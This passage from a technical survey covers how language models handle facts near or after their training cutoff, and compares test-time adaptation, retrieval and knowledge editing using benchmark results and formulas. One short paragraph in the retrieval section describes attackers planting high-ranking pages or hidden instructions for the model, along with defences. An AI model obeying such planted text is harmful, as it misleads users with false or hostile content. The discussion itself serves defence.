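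Private documents were never available for training. A model with a cutoff of last week would still lack a shop's internal refund policy, even if the policy were ten years old and every employee knew it. But the model has read many other refund policies, so it will probably describe a typical one.

A fact can predate a model's training cutoff and still be new enough to be rare in its training data. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on 29 versions of software libraries, which are collections of code that programmers call from their own programs. Every version predates the cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025). These models still did worse on functions that change between versions than on functions that stay the same. The gap grew towards the newest releases, while scores on the stable functions stayed flat.

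*LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to how much code using each version existed when the developers collected their training data. The paper infers this from release dates rather than from a count of the code, but the explanation is plausible. If a function changed a month before the cutoff, the training data can include only a month of examples of the new form, alongside years of examples of the old one. Recent facts are therefore rare in training data at first, and the versions they replace are much better documented.

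### How knowledge fades around the cutoff

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes language models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918, summarises earlier research on this decay. Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models get worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not fix this by itself. Luu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks in 2022 and found that further pretraining recovered only part of the loss. Dhingra and colleagues, also in 2022, built dates into the model so that a user could ask for a fact as of a given year.

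The finding about size seems to hold up. *LibEvoBench* compared three sizes of Qwen3.5, all trained on the same data. The larger models scored higher overall, but all three declined at almost the same rate as the releases got newer. Wang and colleagues argue that bigger models will not solve the problem because, for events after the cutoff, the gap exists by definition. A larger model can store more of its training text, but that text still ends on the same date.

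The most detailed recent measurements come from Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*. They had a language model draft 8,415 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, and kept the 1,713 that they judged impossible to answer before the news broke. One is about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. Finally, they put the scores in date order and used an algorithm to look for sudden drops.

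| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops detected | Average score before the first drop | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

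Grok 4's scores stayed high almost until its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have had its main pretraining on data up to the first date and a smaller update later. One reason to doubt this is that, in their results, five models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot) have their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023. Four companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting their main data in the same week. A change in the questions, or in a source of web text that all four used, would better explain the shared timing.

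A drop in score may reflect refusal as well as ignorance, because instruction tuning can teach a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, even if pretraining covered later events. But GPT-OSS-120B scored poorly even when it answered. It attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after the date at which its scores drop, yet averaged only 0.19 out of 2. If refusals score zero, its attempted answers averaged less than 0.3. The small Gemma 3 4B refused only 12.6% of such questions and averaged 0.14.

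Outdated knowledge can also do harm when a question mentions no date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model answered from older, looser American limits. The EU had made 15 its limit in February 2024, but the benchmark results suggest that Llama's knowledge ends in October 2023. The reply gave no sign that the rules might have changed.

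Not every test finds such a drop. *Test of Time* (2025) had a language model write questions from research papers published over 26 months, and eight leading models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. Existing tests did show a drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, and on Wikipedia-based questions about current facts, but it disappeared when a language model reworded the questions.

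This makes sense for the programming problems. A model can solve a problem it hasn't seen, so a drop after the cutoff suggests that it had memorised some of the older solutions, and rewording makes those less useful. Questions written from a research paper may also contain enough information for the model to work out the answer. The Wikipedia result is harder to explain, because rewording a question can't teach a model a fact from after its cutoff. The new wording may have given away more context or made the older questions harder. A flat curve doesn't show that a model has learned new facts, because the questions may not require any.

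Prompt wording also affects how large the decay looks. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check whether citations are genuine. For papers published after the cutoff, rewording the prompt changed the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between models on the same prompt more than any single figure for the decay.

### What a stated cutoff means

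The newest models are much more up to date than the ones in these studies. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. At that time Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a cutoff of February 2025. Anthropic now lists June 2026 for all four of its current models, including Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's current models therefore lack information from at least the last five months, and GPT-6 Astra from at least the last seven.

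A single cutoff date can mislead, though. Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 in its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025. Anthropic publishes both the date its training data ends and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1. *HALLMARK* concludes that the gap between what a model saw in training and what it can reliably recall matters as much as the cutoff.

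A model's knowledge can also end earlier than the stated date because of what its training data contains. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Pęzik and colleagues, estimated cutoffs from how well models predict dated text. They traced much of the gap between estimated and stated cutoffs to old material in web scrapes and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove. For example, a scrape from 2024 may consist largely of pages that nobody has updated since 2019.

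Asking a model for its training cutoff can produce the wrong date. Grok 4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI had stated.

### The coverage ceiling

Wang and colleagues turn the idea that some questions are beyond any adjustment of the model into a definition. Let f_θ′(x) be the answer that a model with weights θ′ gives to input x, let y be the correct answer, and let L be a loss, meaning a number that is larger for worse answers. Choose a tolerance ε > 0. For any set Θ of possible weights around the original weights θ, the reachable set is

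R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ satisfies E[L(f_θ′(x), y)] ≤ ε}.

It contains every input that at least one available setting of the weights handles well enough on average. If L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then ε = 0.05 means being wrong at most one time in twenty.

The coverage ceiling is R_ε(Θ_feasible), where Θ_feasible is the set of all weights reachable from θ by any practical adjustment. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave "practical" loosely defined. For test-time adaptation it means a few gradient steps on unlabelled inputs, and for full fine-tuning it covers far more. They call an input outside the ceiling "ceiling-bounded".

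Their first claim about the ceiling covers missing knowledge and exact computation. The part about missing knowledge concerns inputs whose correct answer needs information that θ does not entail and that nobody could derive from the data available during use, such as facts from after pretraining and private documents. They claim that such inputs are ceiling-bounded even on the most generous reading of "feasible", because a weight update can encode only information that was in the data used to make it.

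The abstract announces a proof, but the paper offers only an "argument sketch" and acknowledges that a rigorous version would need precise definitions of "feasible" and of the signals available at test time. These gaps matter because the definition as written doesn't support the claim. It requires only that suitable weights exist. For almost any short factual question they do, and a few gradient steps on the correct answer would often produce them. Fine-tuning on the answer is practical for anyone who has it, so on a generous reading of "feasible", the question about Maduro falls inside the ceiling.

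The definition does not require a way to find those weights without already having the fact. We can repair it by replacing the set of feasible weights with a fixed rule A that takes the old weights θ and the test inputs X and returns new weights A(θ, X). We then average the loss over the different ways the fact might have turned out, given what θ and X reveal about it. An input is out of reach if every such rule has an average loss above ε. This version rules out both lucky guesses and concealed answers, and it allows a proof.

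### Why adaptation adds no information

Call the missing fact F and treat it as undecided at the cutoff, like the winner of an election still to come. Test-time adaptation computes new weights

θ′ = g(θ, X, R)

from the old weights, the test inputs and some random choices R, such as the order in which it uses the inputs. The random choices have nothing to do with F. Write I(F; Z) for the mutual information between F and Z, which measures how much knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about F. It is zero when Z is no help at all. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that computing something from Z cannot increase its information about F. Therefore

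I(F; θ′) ≤ I(F; θ, X) = I(F; θ) + I(F; X | θ).

The adapted weights hold no more information about the fact F than the old weights θ and the test inputs X hold together. That total is I(F; θ), the information already in the old weights, plus I(F; X | θ), the information the inputs add. If users would ask the same questions in the same words whoever had won the election, then I(F; X | θ) is zero and adaptation adds no information about the winner. This limit applies to every method that uses only the old weights and the test inputs, whether it lowers entropy, lowers the perplexity of the questions or rewards the majority answer, and however much computation it uses.

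The bound also limits accuracy. Someone who has only θ and X can do no better, on average, than guess the value of F that is most probable given θ and X. Suppose a town picks its mayor after the cutoff by drawing one of eight names from a hat. No adapted copy of the model can name the mayor more than one time in eight on average, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the question is out of reach under the repaired definition.

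Elections are usually more predictable than that, so I(F; θ) may be well above zero even for a future event. Some future facts are entirely predictable. Pęzik and colleagues discarded a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the festival always falls on 5 May. A question about events after the cutoff is therefore beyond the model only if its answer is also hard to predict.

### How adaptation strengthens an outdated answer

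The information bound means that adaptation can't add the fact, and in practice adaptation can make matters worse. Suppose a user asks who holds a certain office. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to the former holder, 0.3 to another politician, and 0.1 to the current holder, who took over after the cutoff.

A model computes such probabilities from raw scores called logits. If z_i is the logit of answer i, then p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}. To lower the entropy H, an adaptation method needs to know how H changes with each logit. Since ∂p_j/∂z_i equals p_i(1 − p_i) when j = i and −p_i p_j otherwise, the result simplifies to

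∂H/∂z_i = −p_i (ln p_i + H).

With these probabilities, H is about 0.898. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so logits with negative gradients rise. The last column shows the probabilities after one step of size 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former holder | 0.60 | −0.232 | 0.68 |
| Another politician | 0.30 | +0.092 | 0.24 |
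| True new holder | 0.10 | +0.140 | 0.08 |

The step raises the logit of the outdated answer and lowers the other two, with the largest cut to the true answer. A logit goes up only if the answer's probability is above e^{−H}, which here is about 0.41. The most probable answer always meets this condition unless all the answers are tied. Further steps move the outdated answer's probability towards 1. A real method changes shared weights instead of separate logits, so the numbers would differ, but the objective favours the same answer.

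Majority voting has the same problem. If the model writes 64 independent answers, as in TTRL, the former holder gets about 38 votes on average, the other politician 19 and the true holder 6. The chance that the true holder gets as many votes as the former one is less than one in a million. Training then rewards the outdated answer. Under the formula from He and colleagues, with a penalty strength of τ = 1, that answer's odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1. Its probability therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and the true holder's falls to about 0.05.

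Lowering the perplexity of the question doesn't help either. "Who is the mayor?" uses the same words before and after the election, so learning to predict them better gives the model no information about who won.

The example also shows why it is not enough for good weights to exist. A small change, raising the new holder's logit by ln 6 (about 1.8), would make the new holder as probable as the former one, but only someone who already knew the answer could tell which logit to raise.

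### Where the argument gives way

The information argument holds only if the test inputs contain no information about the fact, but real inputs often contain some, because questions presuppose things. The *LLMLagBench* question about the New York shooting leaves out the victim's name, but anyone who reads it learns that a fatal shooting took place outside a hotel on 4 December 2024. Employees who ask a company chatbot about private documents will likewise mention project names, deadlines and policies.

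One such question can matter a great deal. In the example of the three politicians, suppose that someone asks when the new holder's term ends. Say this question is 20 times as likely if that person really holds the office as if either of the others does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the new holder is in office rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.69.

Adaptation methods that train on the questions themselves have the best chance of picking up the new name, because they make it more probable after the title of the office. They would also pick up a false rumour, since nobody has checked the premises of the questions. A model can also fail to use information it has been given. When users gave ChatGPT screenshots of the news about Maduro, it dismissed the screenshots as fakes.

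The test stream may contain the text that a later question needs. One user might paste in a news article and ask for a summary, and an hour later another might ask about the event it describes. If the system has trained on the article in the meantime, the adapted copy could in principle answer. Adaptation would then supply a fact that the original weights lacked, which fits the inequality because I(F; X | θ) is no longer zero. This is unreliable, though, because somebody has to paste in the right article first, and a few small gradient steps on one mention may not be enough for the model to recall it, given how poorly models recall library functions with few examples in their training data. Training on pasted text could also expose one user's confidential contract to other users.

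Adaptation can also bring out knowledge that the weights already hold. Mutual information includes everything in the weights, even facts that the model fails to produce when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47% of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, although its stated cutoff is later than all of them, and it may well have been able to answer some of those it refused. If adaptation made it less inclined to refuse, its score would rise and it would appear to have learned facts that it already knew. Wang and colleagues allow for this by restricting their claim to information that the weights θ do not "entail", but they don't explain how to determine what the weights entail.

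Events after a model's release offer a cleaner test, because the released weights can't contain any record of them. If an adapted copy does better than the original on questions about these events whose answers couldn't be predicted, and by more than luck would explain, the information must have come from the test inputs.

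## Supplying missing facts by retrieval

A model that never learned who won an election can still name the winner if its prompt contains a newspaper report of the result. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, uses a search program to find such text and add it to the prompt.

### From question to answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built a typical retrieval system to answer multiple-choice questions about events of 2024. They used three models with about 7 billion weights each, whose training data ended before that year.

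1. Split Wikipedia articles about 2024 into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 300 tokens, so a passage cut off at the end of one is likely to be whole in the next.
2. Convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents its meaning, and store the embeddings in an index. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. Convert the question into an embedding u in the same way. Its similarity to a chunk with embedding v is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d. Take the 20 chunks with the highest scores.
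4. Rerank those 20 with a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together, and keep the best four.
5. Put the four chunks in front of the question, along with three worked examples and an instruction to use only the supplied text.
6. Choose the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability.

Guessing would score 25%. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided and 65.4% with retrieval, and an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B went from 32.6% to 75.3%.

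An older search method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a system without an index, in which the model searches the files itself using terminal commands.

The wording of the question affects the search. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, took questions such as when the Cannes film festival takes place and added typos, made them vaguer or more formal, or padded them with a description of the festival. Typos hurt BM25 less than they hurt embedding search, but padding hurt it more. Formal wording did the least harm. When they gave the models the correct documents directly, most of the damage from light typos disappeared, so light typos do harm mainly by making the search worse.

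### Why retrieval gets past the limit

Test-time adaptation can't add a missing fact F because the old weights θ and the test inputs X may contain no information about it. Retrieval adds a third source, the retrieved text D:

I(F; θ, X, D) = I(F; θ, X) + I(F; D | θ, X).

The last term can be large, because someone may have written D after the fact was settled. In the example of the town that draws its mayor's name from a hat, a model that reads the local paper's report can be right nearly every time instead of one time in eight. The coverage ceiling for the question alone stays the same, because retrieval changes the input and not the weights.

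The search program chooses D from a collection of documents K, so I(F; D | θ, X) can't exceed I(F; K | θ, X). If the shop's refund policy isn't in the collection, no search will find it. The formula measures only what information is available, and the model may still ignore or misread it.

### Searching several times

One search is often not enough. To find out where the director of a certain film was born, a system may have to identify the director before it can look up the birthplace. A search agent is a model that can issue several queries and read the results of each before choosing the next. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, write its history at step t as

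H_t = (q, a₀, d₀, a₁, d₁, …, a_{t−1}, d_{t−1}),

where q is the question, each a is a query and each d is the text it returned. The model generates its next action from H_t. If the action is a query, the system adds the query and its results to the history. If it is an answer, the process ends.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of the search program separately from that of the agent. It has 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and human annotators checked which documents support each answer. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong embedding model. It also needed slightly fewer searches with the embedding model, an average of 21.7 instead of 23.2. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 15.5% to 36.1%.

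Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents on the same questions with the same search program. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33. On 366 questions, some agents found a document sufficient to derive the answer and others didn't. Those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest, so the agents' memories were evidently of little use on these questions.

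For five of the six agents, most errors occurred because the agent never found a sufficient document. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had found at least one in 52% of its errors, so it needed better reading and checking more than better searching.

Depending on the agent, 78% to 94% of searches turned up no new evidence, and unsuccessful runs contained about two to three times as many searches as successful ones. Agents naturally search longer when they can't find the answer, so this doesn't show that searching does harm, but few runs succeeded by searching longer. One question described a place with clues, including a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the remaining clues fit, and named a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and reached the right one, Idaho, with almost the same number of searches. Liu and colleagues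 recommend that agents drop a failed hypothesis sooner and stop once they have enough evidence.

### No search, or a useless one

An agent can skip the search and answer from memory, as ChatGPT appears to have done on the day of Maduro's capture. Yiding Wang and colleagues show that agents can still do this after training. They trained agents based on Qwen2.5 by rewarding correct final answers but not the searches themselves. On seven sets of questions, 23.4% of the 3B agent's runs contained no search, a repeated query or a malformed one. Of these runs, 20% ended in a correct answer, compared with 52% of the others, though harder questions may account for part of the gap.

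To fix this, they train the agent in two stages, rewarding it first for retrieving text that contains the correct answer and then for answering correctly. The share of faulty runs fell to 7.0%, and accuracy was 8.0% higher for the 3B model and 5.6% higher for the 7B model than for strong agents trained only on final answers. Because the first stage never rewards answering from memory, it may also teach agents to search unnecessarily.

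### The right page doesn't come up

Even a good query can miss the page that answers it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that embeddings have a built-in limit. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that ranks exactly that set at the top, with scores at least 2γ above all the others. If every embedding has length 1 and consists of d numbers, then

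C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of size k. The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query embedding, and any two of these must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, yet all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, each embedding needs at least 12 numbers to cover every pair, 425 to cover every set of 100, and 3,296 to cover every set of 1,000. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers.

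The researchers also built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. They also couldn't solve a version with only 46 documents.

But the theorem doesn't explain those failures. It requires only nine numbers per embedding to cover all pairs among 50,000 documents, and the models used at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-document version into 12 numbers by adjusting the embeddings directly. The trained models seem to use far less of the embedding space than they could. The theorem matters more for searches that must return large, arbitrary combinations of documents than for questions like "who is the mayor?".

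BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT because the questions and documents share exact words. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in the small version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one embedding model. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of search and merge the results. A reranker can then sort the candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents in the small version at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. But a reranker can't recover a page that the initial search didn't return.

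### The page doesn't settle the question

A page can be on the right topic without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the passage. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. The plausible answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched the human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

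Retrieval made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of the additional answers were correct, but the models often gave a wrong answer when the retrieved passage didn't contain enough information. These models date from 2024, so the rates may be different for newer ones.

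The models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the passage was insufficient, sometimes by combining part of an answer from the passage with knowledge from training. Declining all such questions would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors from whether the passage was sufficient and the language model's self-reported confidence. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk of error is too high. Among the questions it did answer, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. An agent could also use the sufficiency test to decide whether to search again.

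### The passage contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval is most useful when the model's memory is out of date, which is also when the retrieved text is likely to contradict that memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context–memory conflict and distinguishes it from contradictions between retrieved passages and from inconsistencies within the model's own knowledge.

Experiments have given seemingly conflicting results on whether models follow a passage or their memory when the two disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages, and the model kept its remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares several such experiments, attributes the difference to the quality of the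 evidence. The number of passages also matters. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory when the model was given 50 to 100 passages.

Several coherent passages can usually update a model's outdated knowledge, but they can also override knowledge that is correct. On questions that GPT-5.2 could answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 89.2% to 33.7% when given highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

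Yu and colleagues identified parts of the network that favour memory or context in 2023. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that these parts can switch from one to the other after a small change in the conflict between memory and context, so adjusting one of them is not a dependable fix. It is better to give the model information about whether the passage can be trusted.

### Outdated, false and planted sources

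In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to government agencies for four decades. A legal guide from 2023 is still authentic, but its advice on this point is now wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, added one outdated document, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

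This happened to 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's without any instruction to trust the document, and to 66% and 75% with an instruction to follow it. GPT-5.5 no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right. Telling a model to use only the supplied text, as Zhuoyi Yang's system does, is therefore risky if the collection contains old documents. *HoH* (2025) likewise found that outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant passage.

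Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document with a current date either before or after the guidance changed, and the answers barely differed. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The model then only has to compare dates, but somebody has to record the expiry date first. A less demanding remedy, ranking newer documents higher and looking for signs that one has replaced another, reduced the error rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

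Attackers can also plant text, either by publishing a page designed to rank highly for a certain question or by hiding instructions to the model in a page. Favouring recent documents and applying the sufficiency test don't help, because a false page can carry today's date and contain a plausible answer. Judging by the 96% that Xie and colleagues measured, models can readily accept fluent falsehoods. Limiting the collection to trusted publishers is the most direct protection. Requiring agreement between independent sources also helps, unless the attacker controls several of them.

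### How much the model must already know

Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, that models still need stored knowledge even when they can retrieve facts. They represent the world as a graph G*, where each point is an entity and each line is a true fact linking two entities. Reasoning means finding a path through the graph. For example, if Alice likes pizza and pizza is Italian, a path leads from Alice to Italian food.

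The model starts with only a subset G of the lines. A retrieval query names an entity and returns one of its true neighbours, chosen at random. The system must build its path from lines in G and lines it has retrieved. The question is how many queries this takes when there are n entities.

With no prior knowledge, the number grows like √n for n entities, even if a fact directly links every pair. The system can only search from both ends until the two searches meet, and the chance of a meeting grows as in the birthday problem. For a billion entities, √n is about 32,000.

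Suppose that many of the facts the model knows link entities into one connected group, and that at least a fraction γ of every entity's true neighbours belong to that group. A query about the starting entity then reaches the group with probability at least γ, so reaching it takes at most 1/γ queries on average. The same holds for the target, and known facts supply the path in between. The total therefore averages at most about 2/γ queries, or eight if γ is one quarter, regardless of the graph's size.

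For random graphs, the change between these two situations is abrupt. If the model knows fewer than one link per entity on average, the entities form small, disconnected groups, and it needs roughly √n queries. Well above one link per entity, a giant connected component appears and a constant number of queries is enough. The arrangement of the known links also matters. If the model knows two large clusters completely and lacks only the one fact that joins a random member of each, finding that fact takes a number of queries proportional to n.

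Mistaken knowledge also increases the number of checks needed. If a proposed path has c steps and each is correct with probability at least r, finding and checking a valid path takes about c/r^c checks. For four steps, that is about 6 checks when r = 0.9, but 64 when r = 0.5.

The theory suggests that retrieval can supply a recent fact with little searching when the field is familiar to the model, but will work poorly when the whole field is unfamiliar. However, real search programs rank pages by similarity, so a well-chosen query might find a missing link at once. The experiments with search agents are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Using the same search program, GLM 5.1 retrieved 79% of the sufficient documents and gpt-oss-120b only 52%, a difference that could come from better knowledge or just better queries. Blum and colleagues list testing real models with controlled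 amounts of relevant knowledge as an open problem.

### Training briefly on the retrieved text

Adaptation and retrieval can work together. *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TTARAG, a method that adjusts the model's weights for each question by training on the passages just retrieved.

1. Reset the model to its original weights.
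2. Split each passage into a beginning and an end, normally at the first punctuation mark.
3. Train the model to predict the end from the beginning and the question. The main experiments use three such pairs.
4. Answer the question with the adapted weights and the retrieved passages in the prompt.

For a question q and k passages, the training minimizes

−Σᵢ log P(endᵢ | beginningᵢ, q; θ).

The table gives accuracy in percent. CRAG has 2,706 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics, while BioASQ and PubMedQA have biomedical questions.

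| Model | CRAG, retrieval only | CRAG, TTARAG | BioASQ, retrieval only | BioASQ, TTARAG | PubMedQA, retrieval only | PubMedQA, TTARAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8 | 31.9 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 46.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.5 | 54.1 | 71.8 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 22.0 | 25.7 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 19.8 | 44.8 |

The gains on CRAG were small. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to reason step by step gave almost the same result as TTARAG, 31.6%, and on general topics TTARAG lowered the model's score from 42.4% to 41.5%. The medical gains were much larger. But PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, and ChatGLM's initial 19.8% is worse than guessing, so part of its improvement may come from answering in the expected form.

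TTARAG's weight update can only help the model make better use of the retrieved passages, perhaps by making the field's vocabulary more familiar. It adds no information about the missing fact, because the passages are in the prompt with or without it. Adaptation raised the average time per question from 0.36 to 2.45 seconds, compared with 4.32 seconds for step-by-step reasoning.

### Retrieval compared with changing the weights

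Developers can also put new facts into the weights permanently. Zhuoyi Yang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, continued pretraining on the new documents and supervised fine-tuning on questions about them with correct answers. They compared both with retrieval on their questions about 2024. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
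|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 88.4 |

The comparison favours supervised fine-tuning, which appears to win. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training questions and GPT-4 generated the test questions from the same short passages, so the fine-tuned models had been trained on the same events in the same multiple-choice format. Someone who wants to add this morning's news won't usually have thousands of questions about it. Continued pretraining, which needs only the documents, gained no more than seven points. It may have gained less because the researchers updated only small low-rank matrices. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites evidence that models updated this way learn less than with full fine-tuning, but also forget less.

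*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that retrieval takes few resources to set up but lengthens every prompt, while fine-tuning takes many at first and adds little afterwards. Yang's system adds up to 4,000 tokens to each question. With retrieval, however, correcting a fact requires only replacing a document, and the next answer can use the new version.

Fine-tuning can make a model forget things, but retrieval can't, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Research reviewed in *InstructReplay* found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and hallucinate more once they have learned them. Apparent forgetting is often a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of the ability itself. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing material that represents the old behaviour into the training.

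Knowledge editing tries to change one fact without retraining. It treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key, such as an internal representation of "the mayor of Springfield", into a value that leads to the answer. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to find the W that minimizes

‖WK₁ − V₁‖² + ‖WK₀ − V₀‖².

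K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of the facts to preserve. The edited model can name the new mayor, but the objective does not require it to work out where the new mayor went to school.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, examined this weakness in ROME, a well-known editing method. A network works through its layers in order, so if an edit supplies the mayor's name in a late layer, too few layers remain to look up the school. The model may also give the edited answer when the question asks for something else. Redundant edits raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, from roughly 16% to 32%, but were less specific and made the model's text less natural.

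*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared several approaches on tasks that use new facts for counting, sorting and similar reasoning. The editing method ROME averaged 27.5%, and a newer one, AlphaEdit, averaged 43.2%. Putting the new facts in the prompt scored 54.1%. Training on multi-step questions about the facts did best, at 75% to 78%, compared with 64% to 65% for training on single-step questions. A model can therefore reason with new facts stored in its weights, but the developer has to train it to do so.

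Experiments by Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, support the same conclusion. Their models recalled single facts about invented people, including birthdays and the names of closest friends, with 97% accuracy, but failed when asked directly for the birthday of someone's closest friend. Training on combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in that training, but not about anyone else. A search agent can avoid the problem by looking up the friend and then the birthday, but both searches must succeed. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently, the agent finds both facts only 81% of the time.

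## Exact and long computations inside a fixed network

There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so no document lists all their products, and retrieval can't supply the answer for an arbitrary pair. The model has to calculate it, though the question contains everything needed to do so. The model might fail because no setting of the weights would make the network perform the calculation, because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it, or because the model has learned every step but makes a mistake somewhere in a long series of them. Wang and colleagues place exact arithmetic above the coverage ceiling, beyond any feasible change to the weights, but most of the evidence concerns the second and third explanations.

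### A fixed number of layers per token

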